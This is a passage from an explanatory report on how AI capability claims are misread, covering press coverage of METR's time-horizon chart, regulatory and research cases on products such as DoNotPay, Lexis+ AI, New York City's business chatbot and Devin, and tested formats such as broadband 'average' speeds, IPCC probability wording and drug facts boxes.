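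The articles also differ on how bad the models are at judgment. Faisal says that no model cleared METR's bar. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

Press accounts can also change the rate of growth. Newsroom America attributes a doubling time of four months to METR's original chart, while Coast FM gives seven months. Seven months is close to the long-run trend that Kwa defends. Four months is nearer to the recent pace, since Kwa reported in January that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, or doubled about every three and a half months.

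### Corrections and criticism

Several journalists have tried to correct these readings. In February 2026, MIT Technology Review called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". METR's Sydney Von Arx told the magazine that people were "reading too much into the graph". The journalist Derek Thompson later quoted the remark in an article listing myths about the chart. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) compared the chart to a Rorschach test. Optimists cite it as evidence that AI will soon match skilled humans at most work, and safety campaigners cite it as evidence of approaching catastrophe. Some chief executives have changed their companies' strategies because AI might replace whole departments. The Star pointed out that the chart measures neither job losses nor the chance of an AI takeover.

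In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus blamed the people who shared METR's time horizons paper more than the people who wrote it. He acknowledged that the paper doesn't claim its findings apply to tasks in general, but found that social media posts did. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* similarly notes that the paper covers the gaps between its tests and real work, but that later discussion has often overlooked them.

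*Misplaced panic over AI progress*, from Marcus's newsletter, argues that succeeding at 16-hour tasks half the time is "genuinely transformative" for a researcher who checks the output, but "a disaster" for a company that sends it straight to customers. A journalist who omitted the 50% success rate would therefore mislead the company much more than the researcher.

A more recent criticism is that even the stated success rate doesn't hold outside METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with OpenAI and Google data on tasks the companies' staff gave to AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

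Those ratios are less exact than they look, because Naam estimated the time horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than using METR's measurements for these models. But a rough comparison without that conversion supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's agents had a 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks, which suggests that their 50% horizon on that work is only a few hours, or at most a tenth of a working week.

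Both numbers can be right even though they differ this much. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while OpenAI's staff assign work that may depend on months of earlier decisions. The human times also differ, because a task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might take METR's newcomers a week. Naam's title is therefore too strong. METR's chart may be a good measure of progress on well-defined software tasks and still be a poor guide to how much of an employee's week AI can take over.

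### What officials take from the figure

Nguyen and Fithian write that METR's chart helped to prompt calls to slow down AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. They also cite the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's comparison of the chart to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising atmospheric carbon dioxide that shaped climate policy.

That influence doesn't show that anyone has misunderstood the chart. No published study appears to have tested what legislators or officials understand by a time horizon, or by the statement that AI "can do" a task of a certain length. A politician who quotes the figure without the success rate may have had a full briefing and shortened it for a speech, or may have seen only a headline, so the quote alone doesn't show what the politician believed.

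The argument for a slowdown may not depend on the success rate. It depends mostly on how fast AI is improving, which is the best-supported part of METR's work, and METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. The success rate mainly affects when AI will reach a given level. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon, a gap of a little over three doublings. If that gap stayed the same and horizons doubled every seven months, models would succeed on 12-hour tasks 80% of the time about two years after they first succeeded half the time. If horizons doubled every four months, the delay would be just over a year.

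An official preparing for cyberattacks may find a 50% success rate too strict a standard, since attackers can often retry. At a 20% success rate, the illustrative model's horizon would be about 79 hours, though METR had no tasks that long when it published the earlier figures. A 50% standard is far too lenient for an official deciding whether software can process benefit claims without supervision, and a horizon measured on programming tasks would be poor evidence for that decision anyway.

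Some official documents separate what a system can do from how dependably it does it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts chaired by Bengio, describes AI agents as able to "reliably" complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. That is close to METR's 80% horizons for the leading models of late 2025, and much shorter than METR's 50% horizon of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5. The report also calls AI performance "jagged", because leading systems still fail at some tasks that seem simple. A minister who read only this summary would get a cautious picture of what agents could do at the time.

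In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported that models completed apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks 50% of the time on average, up from about 10% in early 2024. It also reported that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models "can complete" unassisted was doubling roughly every eight months, but a reader of the summary could not tell how often models succeeded at tasks of that length.

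Researchers could test whether a reported success rate affects officials by giving them briefings that differ only in that rate and asking how much human checking they would pay for.

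## Products sold on claims that typical use did not bear out

Customers may buy a product because of a capability claim, so misreading one can harm them more than it harms a newspaper reader. In a few cases, a regulator, a journalist or a team of researchers has compared a seller's claim with what the product did. These cases show how a gap between the two can arise and what harm it can do, but not how common such gaps are, because people mostly investigate products that seem to have gone wrong. The investigators don't appear to have surveyed customers about how they understood the claims, so the cases are only indirect evidence of misreading.

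Misreading matters when a figure is true only under narrow conditions and customers take it to be general, or when the seller gives no figure and customers have to guess one. Some products fall short for other reasons. If a company invents a success rate, for example, customers can understand the claim correctly and still be deceived. The table gives each product's main problem, though several had more than one.

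| Product | Claim | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay, a legal service | "the world's first robot lawyer" | Nobody had tested it against a lawyer, according to the regulator |
| Pieces, which drafts hospital summaries | Severe errors in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries | Texas called the rate "likely inaccurate"; the company disagrees |
| Workado's detector of AI-written text | 98.3% accurate | The figure came from academic text |
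| Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool | "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" | The promise covered the citations, not the answers |
| New York City's business chatbot | A "one-stop shop" for business owners | No success rate |
| Devin, a coding agent | "can plan and execute complex engineering tasks" | No success rate in the sentence |

### Claims with little evidence behind them

DoNotPay charged subscribers $36 every two months for help with consumer and legal problems. It told customers they could sue anyone "at the press of a button" and generate "perfectly valid" legal documents. Its website also carried a quotation, credited to the Los Angeles Times, that began, "What this robot lawyer can do is astonishingly similar". According to the FTC's *Complaint* against the company, the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site where the newspaper hosts young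 people's writing.

The Federal Trade Commission alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service worked like a human lawyer. Its employees had not checked the quality of most of the legal documents, and it had hired no lawyers to do so. When a customer wanted to sue over an assault, the service asked for only a short phrase about the incident, then produced a half-page letter containing that phrase, a demand for money and a warning about going to court. Some advertised features, such as a customized residential lease, were not available.

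In January 2025, the FTC finalized an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. A company spokesperson, quoted in the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*, said that DoNotPay had admitted no liability and that the complaint concerned "a few hundred customers some years ago" who had used services it had long since discontinued.

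The quotation on the website included the word "can", but if the FTC is right, DoNotPay had not measured a best case that customers could mistake for typical performance. Even a cautious customer who took "can" to mean "sometimes does" would have been wrong about the missing lease.

A member of the public asked the FTC to make DoNotPay publish disclaimers about possible inaccuracies. The FTC declined because its order against DoNotPay already required the company to have competent and reliable evidence before making claims about legal services. Requiring evidence seems the better rule for a product that nobody has tested, since a warning that it may make mistakes would give a customer very little idea of how often it does. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chairman, wrote that the agency was holding AI companies to the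 same standard of honesty as every other industry. He had no objection to a company selling something less capable than a lawyer if it advertises the product honestly.

The dispute over Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells software for drafting summaries of hospital patients' records, concerned the precise error rates it claimed. In August 2023, the company announced that it had generated a million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1% (Pieces Technologies, 2023). (A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact.) Its later advertising put the severe rate at less than 1 per 100,000, a hundred times lower.

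In a million hospital summaries, the earlier limit would allow up to 1,000 severe errors and the later one up to ten. The software may have improved, since the chief executive said in 2023 that the error rate was falling rapidly. The company may also have changed what it counted as severe. A simpler possibility is that someone mistook a proportion for a percentage. The 2023 announcement gave the rate in one place as "<.001", which is 0.1%, and the later advertising used 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations. Nothing published shows which explanation is right.

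The Texas attorney general's office investigated and said the advertised rates were "likely inaccurate". According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the agreement imposed no financial penalty but required Pieces to disclose more clearly how it describes its products' performance and what harm the products could cause. Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its figures and accused the attorney general's office of misrepresenting the agreement in its press release.

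The attorney general does not seem to have published a competing error rate, so outsiders can't tell how far off the advertised one was, if at all. To verify with 95% confidence the claim that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. Pieces did not say in its 2023 announcement how many of its million summaries anyone had checked. It did say that human supervision of the system helped keep the rate low, so a hospital would need to know whether its own summaries would get the same supervision.

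### Errors measured in ordinary use

A hospital pilot of similar software produced less impressive but more useful numbers. Clinicians used AI-written drafts in their own work and recorded what was wrong with them. The medical information service epocrates reports that clinicians gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries, rating 88 as having no potential for harm, one as likely to cause moderate harm, and none as likely to cause severe harm or death. The clinicians' average burnout score also fell during the pilot, from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4.

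These results describe typical performance because they come from the setting in which people used the drafts. The sample is too small to measure rare errors precisely. Finding no severe problem in 100 summaries is compatible with a true rate of about 3%, which is thousands of times higher than the rate Pieces advertised. The pilot didn't test any seller's claim, so it is not evidence for or against Pieces.

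The pilot shows how much a "hallucination rate" can leave out. Made-up content was a problem in only 2% of cases, but missing information was a problem in 25% and factual mistakes in 20%. Some of the missing items were events that happened after the software had written its overnight draft. A seller could truthfully advertise that its summaries rarely contain made-up content, and a doctor could reasonably but wrongly conclude that they are complete.

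### An accuracy rate from academic text

Workado, formerly called Content at Scale, sold a tool for deciding whether a person or an AI system had written a text. It advertised on its website that the tool could "predict with 98.3% accuracy", a figure that was true only under narrow conditions. It aimed the tool mainly at marketers, advertisers and students.

According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Workado, students in Norway had trained the model Workado used for an undergraduate thesis and made it freely available under a name that included the words "academic detector". They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% figure came from the students' own tests on academic text. They also published results from tests on other kinds of writing, but Workado did not use those results in its advertising.

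| The students' test | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on academic text | 98.3% |
| Best accuracy on non-academic text by people and AI | 74.5% |
| Share of AI-written, non-academic text that the model identified | 53.2% |

The 98.3% figure was an average rather than the best of several attempts, and it fairly described how the model performed on text like its training data. But Workado's customers mostly wanted to check blog posts and marketing copy. Even a careful reader of the advertisement would have missed the problem, because the company also said that it had trained the detector on blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that this claim about the training data was untrue.

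The FTC's own press release of April 2025 gave the detector's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content as 53%, but 53.2% was the share of AI-written text that the model caught. That figure leaves out how the model handled text written by people. An official also said that the product "did no better than a coin toss", though the model's best overall accuracy was 74.5%.

The difference affects what a user should do with the tool. Suppose both figures come from the same test, and half the texts in it were AI-written. The model must then have recognised about 96% of the human-written texts. When it flagged a text as AI-written, it would have been right about 93% of the time. That is much better than a coin toss but still far too unreliable to convict a student of cheating. When it passed a text as human, it would have been wrong about a third of the time. The FTC's comparison with a coin toss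 is therefore fair for AI-written marketing copy, as the agency used it in the complaint, but not for the product as a whole.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025). The FTC gave the order final approval in a 3–0 vote. The order prohibits Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement. A test on academic abstracts would presumably no longer be enough to support a claim about blog posts.

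### Real citations and wrong answers

Lawyers have good reason to worry about hallucinations, because courts have punished some lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT invented. Companies that sell legal databases offered retrieval-augmented generation as a solution. The software searches the database for relevant documents, then gives them to a language model along with the lawyer's question. The model can base its answer on those documents instead of on its training data.

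LexisNexis advertised that its tool Lexis+ AI, which uses this method, "delivers 100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, said the method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Neither company published evidence for its claim.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested the claims. They wrote more than 200 legal questions, registered their plan in advance and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly asserted that a source supported a statement, and as incomplete if it did not address the question or gave no citation for a factual claim. By these standards, the tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers.

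| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | About 17% | About 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | About 33% | About 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | Less than 23% | About 17% | More than 40% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about equally often, but Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. When it did give a complete answer, it was therefore about twice as likely as Lexis+ AI to be wrong. A buyer who compared only the hallucination rates would have thought the tools equally dependable.

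Whether these results contradict LexisNexis's claim depends on the meaning of "linked". When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it named *Luther v. Locke* and gave a citation. The case exists, so the citation was free of hallucination in the sense that LexisNexis seems to have intended. But another judge had written the opinion, and it was not notable. In another answer, the tool described a legal rule as good law and linked to a real case that had overruled it.

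LexisNexis later stated the limits of its promise more openly. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it promised "not perfection", only that the linked citations would be free of hallucinations. That promise is useful, because fictional cases were the error that had embarrassed lawyers most. But a busy lawyer could easily miss the word "linked" and read "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" as a claim about the answers, just as many homeowners did not recall the "up to" in the window advertisement. Nobody has tested how lawyers interpret the phrase, and they may well read qualifications more closely than homeowners in a shopping mall.

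Thomson Reuters objected to the first version of the Stanford study, which compared Lexis+ AI with its own Ask Practical Law AI. TaxProf Blog's *Updated Stanford Report Finds High Hallucination Rates On Westlaw AI* recounts that many people thought this was the wrong comparison, so the researchers added Thomson Reuters's main research tool, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. It hallucinated almost twice as often as the other two. Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests had shown a lower rate, but did not publish them.

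There are good reasons not to treat 17% to 33% as the error rate in an ordinary law office. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* explains that its questions were designed to probe the tools, and some were about judges who don't exist, which few lawyers would ask about. Classifying the answers also took judgment. When a second person labelled answers independently, the two labels agreed 85.4% of the time. Still, the error rate on everyday questions would have to be far lower than on these to be "nearly zero".

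The tools did hallucinate less than GPT-4, the general-purpose model the researchers compared them with, so the companies could have truthfully advertised an improvement. Magesh and colleagues also thought the tools could be valuable as a first step in research. That claim is more modest than those in the advertisements, but it would probably have interested many lawyers.

The researchers finished testing in April 2024. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon afterwards and another product, Protégé, in January 2025. Thomson Reuters released a new version of its legal assistant, CoCounsel, that August. The study covers none of these newer products, which may be much more accurate.

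Mistakes have nevertheless reached the courts. In April 2026, in *U.S. v. Farris*, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after the August release. As LLRX describes the decision, the brief cited real cases but contained false quotations and misleading arguments, and the court held the lawyer responsible for not checking the work. In 2023, an earlier owner of CoCounsel advertised that the product "does not make up facts", though it has changed a great deal since then. One faulty brief does not show how many accurate ones lawyers have prepared with the same tool. It does show that checking whether the cited cases exist is not enough, which a lawyer reassured by "hallucination-free citations" could miss.

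### A chatbot that was right once

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about the city's rules. The city called it a "one-stop shop" and gave no success rate. Most people would have taken this to mean that the chatbot was usually right. It was on the city's official website, and a business owner would expect a government service to give accurate information about the law.

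Reporters at The Markup, a technology news site, and THE CITY, a local news outlet, began testing New York City's business chatbot in 2024. When they asked whether a shop could refuse cash, the chatbot said yes, although the city had banned cashless shops in 2020. It also gave wrong answers about whether employers may take their workers' tips and whether they must tell staff about schedule changes, according to Kowatek's *NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out 'dangerously inaccurate' information*.

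A single correct answer can be weak evidence of how a chatbot usually performs. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether landlords had to accept housing vouchers, which help low-income tenants pay rent, it correctly said yes. According to The Markup's *Businesses are being told to break the law*, ten of the reporter's colleagues then asked the same question, and the chatbot told all ten that landlords did not have to accept them.

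If the city had demonstrated the chatbot with the first of those conversations, the demonstration would have been genuine, because the chatbot *could* answer the question. But it answered correctly in 1 of 11 attempts (9%), and with so few, the true rate could have been anywhere from almost zero to about 41%. A landlord who asked several times and went with the most common answer would almost certainly have got the wrong one.

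A city spokesperson defended the chatbot by saying that it had "already provided thousands of people with timely, accurate answers", without mentioning its failures. The claim may well be true, but the chatbot could have been right nine times in ten or one time in ten, depending on how many people had asked.

The Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reported that Mayor Eric Adams conceded the chatbot's answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept it online. A business owner had already complained about the errors to the head of a trade association for restaurants and bars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (January 2026) reported that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, planned to shut it down. The chatbot's foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000 to build.

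### Devin and the figure that held up

Cognition, an AI company, introduced Devin in March 2024. Wu (2024) wrote in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* that Devin "can plan and execute complex engineering tasks requiring thousands of decisions", and that it can learn over time and fix mistakes. These statements do not indicate how often Devin succeeds.

*Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) describes how a team at the research company Answer.AI tried Devin on 20 tasks. It succeeded at three and failed at 14, and the other three were inconclusive. Two of the successes came early, when the team watched it connect software services and build working applications. They were then puzzled to see it struggle with tasks that seemed simpler. Like the participants who saw a model solve one of Vafa and colleagues' football puzzles, the team had reasonably but wrongly generalised from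 a success.

The team could find no pattern to which tasks Devin would complete. The time they spent trying to rescue failed attempts frustrated them more than the failures did. This kind of unpredictability, which the Princeton researchers measure separately from accuracy, made Devin less useful than its success rate alone would suggest.

An engineer at another company, Liquid AI, had a similar experience. In *Testing Devin* (2024), the engineer reports giving Devin ten tasks, at a total cost of $212. Only the simplest succeeded completely, and one other succeeded partly.

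Both trials were small and informal, and the users chose the tasks. With three successes in 20, Devin's true success rate on tasks like Answer.AI's could have been anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Neither trial proves that Wu's sentences were false, because Devin may well have completed some complex tasks, which would make the sentences true on the more permissive theories of "can".

At the launch, however, Cognition had also reported that Devin fixed about 14% of a sample of real software faults without help, far more than earlier systems. Answer.AI measured a success rate of 15%, and Liquid AI measured 10%. The figures are this close partly by luck, since the samples were small and the tasks differed, but a customer who had relied on the 14% would have known roughly what to expect. The claim that Devin "can plan and execute complex engineering tasks" suggested much better performance and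 was much easier to remember.

Four months after the first trial, the engineer at Liquid AI was satisfied with Devin. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) compares the tool to having three to five interns per engineer and calls it a good investment at $500 a month. The engineer still found that it failed when a task became slightly more complex, and that a person had to finish its work, which limited how many tasks one engineer could supervise. Cognition had described Devin as completing tasks "for you to review", and the tool was worth its price to someone willing to do that reviewing, even though it often failed.

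## Wording and reporting formats that have been tested

Devin's published success rate was a better guide for customers than the claim about what it "can" do. Advertising regulators, climate researchers and medical researchers have tried replacing or supplementing vague claims with such figures. Some also tested how readers responded, which designers of AI reporting formats have rarely done.

### From "up to" to "average"

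British guidance on broadband advertising is a useful comparison because it moved from something like a best case to something like typical performance. Providers could once advertise a service's theoretical maximum speed, although CAP and BCAP, the committees that write the advertising codes, acknowledged that no user would reach it. From April 2012, at least 10% of customers had to be able to get an advertised "up to" speed. Since May 2018, the committees have recommended advertising an "average" speed that at least half of customers can get at peak time, between 8 and 10 pm. A provider may use another measure but has to justify it if someone complains.

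The Advertising Standards Authority, which enforces the codes, commissioned research before the change. Hollings and Roper (2016), in *Qualitative research for broadband speed*, describe 14 discussions with groups of six people and 12 individual interviews. People who knew little about broadband tended to assume they would get the "up to" speed, and those who knew more expected to get close to it. Many had overlooked the words "up to". Some called the claim dishonest when they learned that only 10% of customers had to be able to get the speed.

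Complaints about speed claims had fallen by 60% since the 10% rule began, but this may not mean that customers understood the advertisements. Average speeds had also risen more than fourfold, so fewer people may have had a reason to complain.

The researchers showed people several alternatives.

| Wording | Typical reactions |
|---|---|
| "Up to", with a note that at least 10% of customers get this speed | More honest, but less attractive |
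| "Average" | Some felt more confident of getting about this speed; others asked whether it covered peak hours or their own area |
| "Typical" range, covering 80% of customers | Most expected to fall within the range; some took it for the lowest and highest possible speeds |
| Minimum | Many liked it as a guarantee; a few thought such low numbers wouldn't sell |

None of these wordings let people work out what speed they would get at home. The researchers spoke to only 96 people and reported their reactions but did not measure how accurate their expectations were. The study is therefore better evidence of how people reason about such claims than of which wording works best.

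CAP and BCAP then consulted on four options: a median speed or a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, each measured either at peak time or over 24 hours. They rejected ranges because customers might read a range as a prediction for their own home, and tended to overestimate where in the range they would fall. Ranges are also harder to compare, especially on a billboard or the radio.

The hours measured also affected the average speed. According to CAP and BCAP's *Consultation on speed claims in broadband advertising (2017)*, BT pointed out that a cable service sold as "up to 200 Mbps" (megabits per second) averaged 173.1 Mbps over the whole day but 149.5 Mbps at peak time. Virgin Media, a cable company, preferred the 24-hour figure and cited a survey in which only 5% of people could identify peak time. The committees replied that peak time occurs whether or not customers can identify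 it. An AI developer makes a similar choice when it reports an average at maximum effort instead of at the setting most customers use.

Advertised speeds soon fell. Engadget's *New rules are killing deceptive broadband ads in the UK* (2018) reports that the cheapest packages went from "up to 17 Mbps" to 10 or 11 Mbps, a drop of 41%. Across all packages of up to 100 Mbps from the 12 biggest providers, the drop was 15%. Virgin Media's advertised speeds rose, however, and TalkTalk stopped advertising speeds. TalkTalk's response shows a weakness in any rule about figures, since a seller can comply by giving none.

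The new averages may still have been too high for many homes. ISPReview (2018) compared them with speed tests that the consumer group Which? had run. Packages that Sky and the Post Office now advertised at an average of 11 Mbps had delivered about 6 Mbps in the tests, and those advertised at 34 or 35 Mbps had delivered 22 Mbps. Poor home Wi-Fi could explain some of the difference.

No published study appears to have measured whether customers' expectations became more accurate after 2018. They probably did, since many people had taken the advertised number more or less at face value and the new number was closer to what they would get.

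American advertisers face several competing standards for "up to" claims, which an article on JD Supra traces through the FTC's decisions. Since at least 1983, the agency has asked whether "an appreciable number" of consumers could get the maximum result. In its 2012 settlements with window companies, it required evidence that all or almost all of them would. In 2024, it accused Arise Virtual Solutions of deceiving people by promising "up to $18 per hour", because readers would think they were likely to earn that much and virtually nobody did. Arise settled for $7 million and must have evidence that any earnings it advertises are typical of similar workers. Commissioner Ferguson complained that the standard kept changing. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, replied that the test had always been whether a claim would mislead a reasonable consumer, which depends on the context. A seller whose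 product gives one customer in five the maximum result might pass the "appreciable number" test but would fail the standards from 2012 and 2024.

### Putting the number in the sentence

A writer can also keep a vague word and put a number beside it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, defines "very likely" and similar terms this way. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand these terms.

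In one study, 223 people read sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the probabilities the sentences were meant to convey. Some people saw only the words, and some could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions. Others read sentences that included the numbers, such as "very likely (greater than 90%)". Without numbers in the sentence, people's estimates were too close to 50% and varied with their opinions about climate change. Including the numbers brought the estimates closer to the official meanings, and people agreed more with one another, whatever their politics.

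In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), Budescu and colleagues confirmed the main results in 24 countries and 17 languages. Printing the numerical range in the sentence only partly corrected readers' estimates, many of which still fell outside that range.

These experiments suggest that a developer who writes "can" should put the success rate beside the claim instead of in an appendix. They also suggest that the rate would correct underestimates as well as overestimates.

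### Drug facts boxes

American magazine advertisements for prescription drugs usually come with a page of small print about risks. The physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin proposed replacing it with a drug facts box, a one-page table that shows trial results for people who took the drug and people who didn't. With Gilbert Welch, they tested the idea in *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (2009).

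Two randomized trials tested drug facts boxes by post, each with more than 200 American adults. Everyone received advertisements for two real drugs, with the usual small print for the control group and drug facts boxes in its place for the other group. One trial used two heartburn drugs, one of which was much more effective. The other used drugs for preventing heart attacks and strokes, including a statin.

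| | Small print | Drug facts box |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that one heartburn drug was much more effective | 8% | 70% |
| Knew that the heartburn drugs had similar side effects | 38% | 80% |
| Would choose the better heartburn drug if both were free | 31% | 68% |
| Correctly stated how much the statin reduced risk | 9% | 72% |

In the control group, 65% of people overestimated the statin's benefit at least tenfold. The box therefore corrected a large error for most readers, although more than a quarter still got the size of the benefit wrong. It also changed what people said they would choose, which neither the broadband research nor the climate experiments measured.

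The people in the trials had agreed to fill in a survey and could presumably look at the box while they answered. Someone leafing through a magazine might never read the box. But the results show that ordinary adults can use a table of success rates if they look at it.

### What STREAM asks of a test report

The most detailed proposal on interpreting AI scores concerns dangerous capabilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The criteria cover how testers built and graded the test, how they drew out the model's performance, what the model scored, and how people scored on the same questions.

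Several criteria are about what a score means. For full credit, a report must do the following:

- State which scores would indicate that the model has or lacks the dangerous capability, and whether the testers chose those thresholds before running the test.
- Give suitable summary figures, usually the average and the maximum, with a margin of error and the number of runs.
- Compare the score with human performance, or explain why that isn't possible and offer another comparison.
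- State what results would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer had registered this in advance.
- Describe any notable disagreements about what the results mean.

In an invented example, testers plan to use a multiple-choice test, on which human novices score 60%, to assess a model's skill at fixing laboratory problems. They decide beforehand that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model *lacks* expert skill, because the test is easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence that the model *has* expert skill, and more tests would be needed. A reader who saw only "the model scored 65%" could easily take it as stronger evidence of expert skill than it is.

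In a second invented example, a system scores 47.3% on average over ten runs and 68.8% on its best run. If the 60% threshold applied to that test, the average would fall below it and the best run above it, so testers need to say which figure they will compare with the threshold.

STREAM grades only how developers report a test, so an honest description of a poor test could get full marks. Its designers consulted 23 experts and had five people grade two real model reports, to check that the criteria were clear enough to apply consistently. They did not test whether policymakers or the public better understood reports that met the standard.

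### AI formats that readers have tried

Some researchers have tested AI reporting formats on readers, but none seems to have tested whether a format helps people understand how often a system succeeds. Nobody seems to have tested the VERSIO-AI checklist on readers, or the Evaluation Cards that Reuel and colleagues designed after interviewing ten stakeholders.

In the largest experiment, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (*Impact Assessment Card*, 2025) compared a one-page card about an AI system's risks and benefits with a full report. They asked 235 people, including developers, compliance experts and members of the public, to write emails supporting or opposing proposed systems, using the card for one system and the report for another. Emails written with the card scored 3.3 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.1 for the report, and took less time to write.

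The difference is large, but two of the paper's own authors marked the emails, though without knowing which format each writer had used. They gave high marks for specific arguments on topics such as risks, data and benefits, so a person could earn a high mark and still misunderstand the system's error rate. Some participants also thought the card was too simple for a complex decision.

In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), every participant doubted that an analyst without AI expertise would understand a model card, the standard document describing a model. For *What's documented in AI?* (2024), researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 models that had little or no documentation. Downloads rose significantly in one of two batches, which suggests that the cards attracted users, but downloads don't measure whether users understood the models better.

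The closest test of a stated success rate comes from economics. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) had 377 participants judge whether people in photographs were over 21, with recommendations from an AI system. About half were told how accurate the system was. Both groups showed the same broad patterns. Participants barely changed their estimate when a recommendation confirmed a confident first guess, and moved further towards the recommendation when it contradicted one. The experiment studied how people revise their beliefs, so it is weak evidence on how well they understand an accuracy figure.

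The first impression a claim makes can also persist after people have used the model. In Morabito, McDonald and colleagues' *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 people read a page describing a model and then used a model for three tasks, but for some of them the model they used was stronger or weaker than the one described. People who read the flattering description initially rated the model's intelligence at 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.8 for those who read the unflattering one. The gap narrowed with use but did not close, even though the quality of the work depended on the model used, not the description.

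Unlike the earlier studies of users, this experiment gave people a claim to read. It varied how capable the model seemed, using scores out of four for reasoning, speed and creativity, but did not compare "can" with a success rate. The session was also short, and people who use a model every day for months may rely less on its advertising.

### Rewriting one claim

Suppose a developer wants to advertise that "the agent can resolve customer refunds". The developer has tested the agent on 100 simulated refund requests, eight times each, at its default settings. The data in this table are invented.

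| | Full-price orders | Discounted orders | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 86 | 14 | 100 |
| Correct in all eight runs | 58 | 0 | 58 |
| Correct in some runs | 28 | 4 | 32 |
| Never correct | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Correct attempts | 640 of 688 (93%) | 16 of 112 (14%) | 656 of 800 (82%) |

The single-attempt rate (pass@1) is 82%, and the agent succeeded every time on 58% of requests (pass^8). Two-thirds of its 144 failures were on discounted orders, where it usually refunded the full price. The developer could write:

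> In tests with simulated customers and default settings, the agent attempted each of 100 requests eight times. It issued the correct refund in 82% of attempts, and in all eight attempts for 58 of the requests. Most failures involved discounted orders.

This sentence has 33 words to the original's six, so it takes more effort to read, and the difference between 82% and 58% may puzzle people who haven't seen such figures before. But the original doesn't specify whether "resolve" means paying the money or explaining the refund policy, and it would be just as true of an agent that had succeeded only once. A shop owner could learn from the longer sentence that the agent makes mistakes on about one refund in five, and that a person should handle the discounted orders.

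If space is short, the developer could write, "In tests, the agent got about four in five refunds right, but usually failed on discounted orders." This 17-word version omits the 58% figure, which matters most to someone who wants the agent to work unsupervised.

The choice between "82%" and "82 in 100" probably matters less. Bogucka and colleagues cite research in which frequencies helped people who struggle with numbers, but Woloshin and Schwartz (2011) found in *Communicating Data About the Benefits and Harms of Treatment* that people understood percentages slightly better.

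### Objections to adding figures

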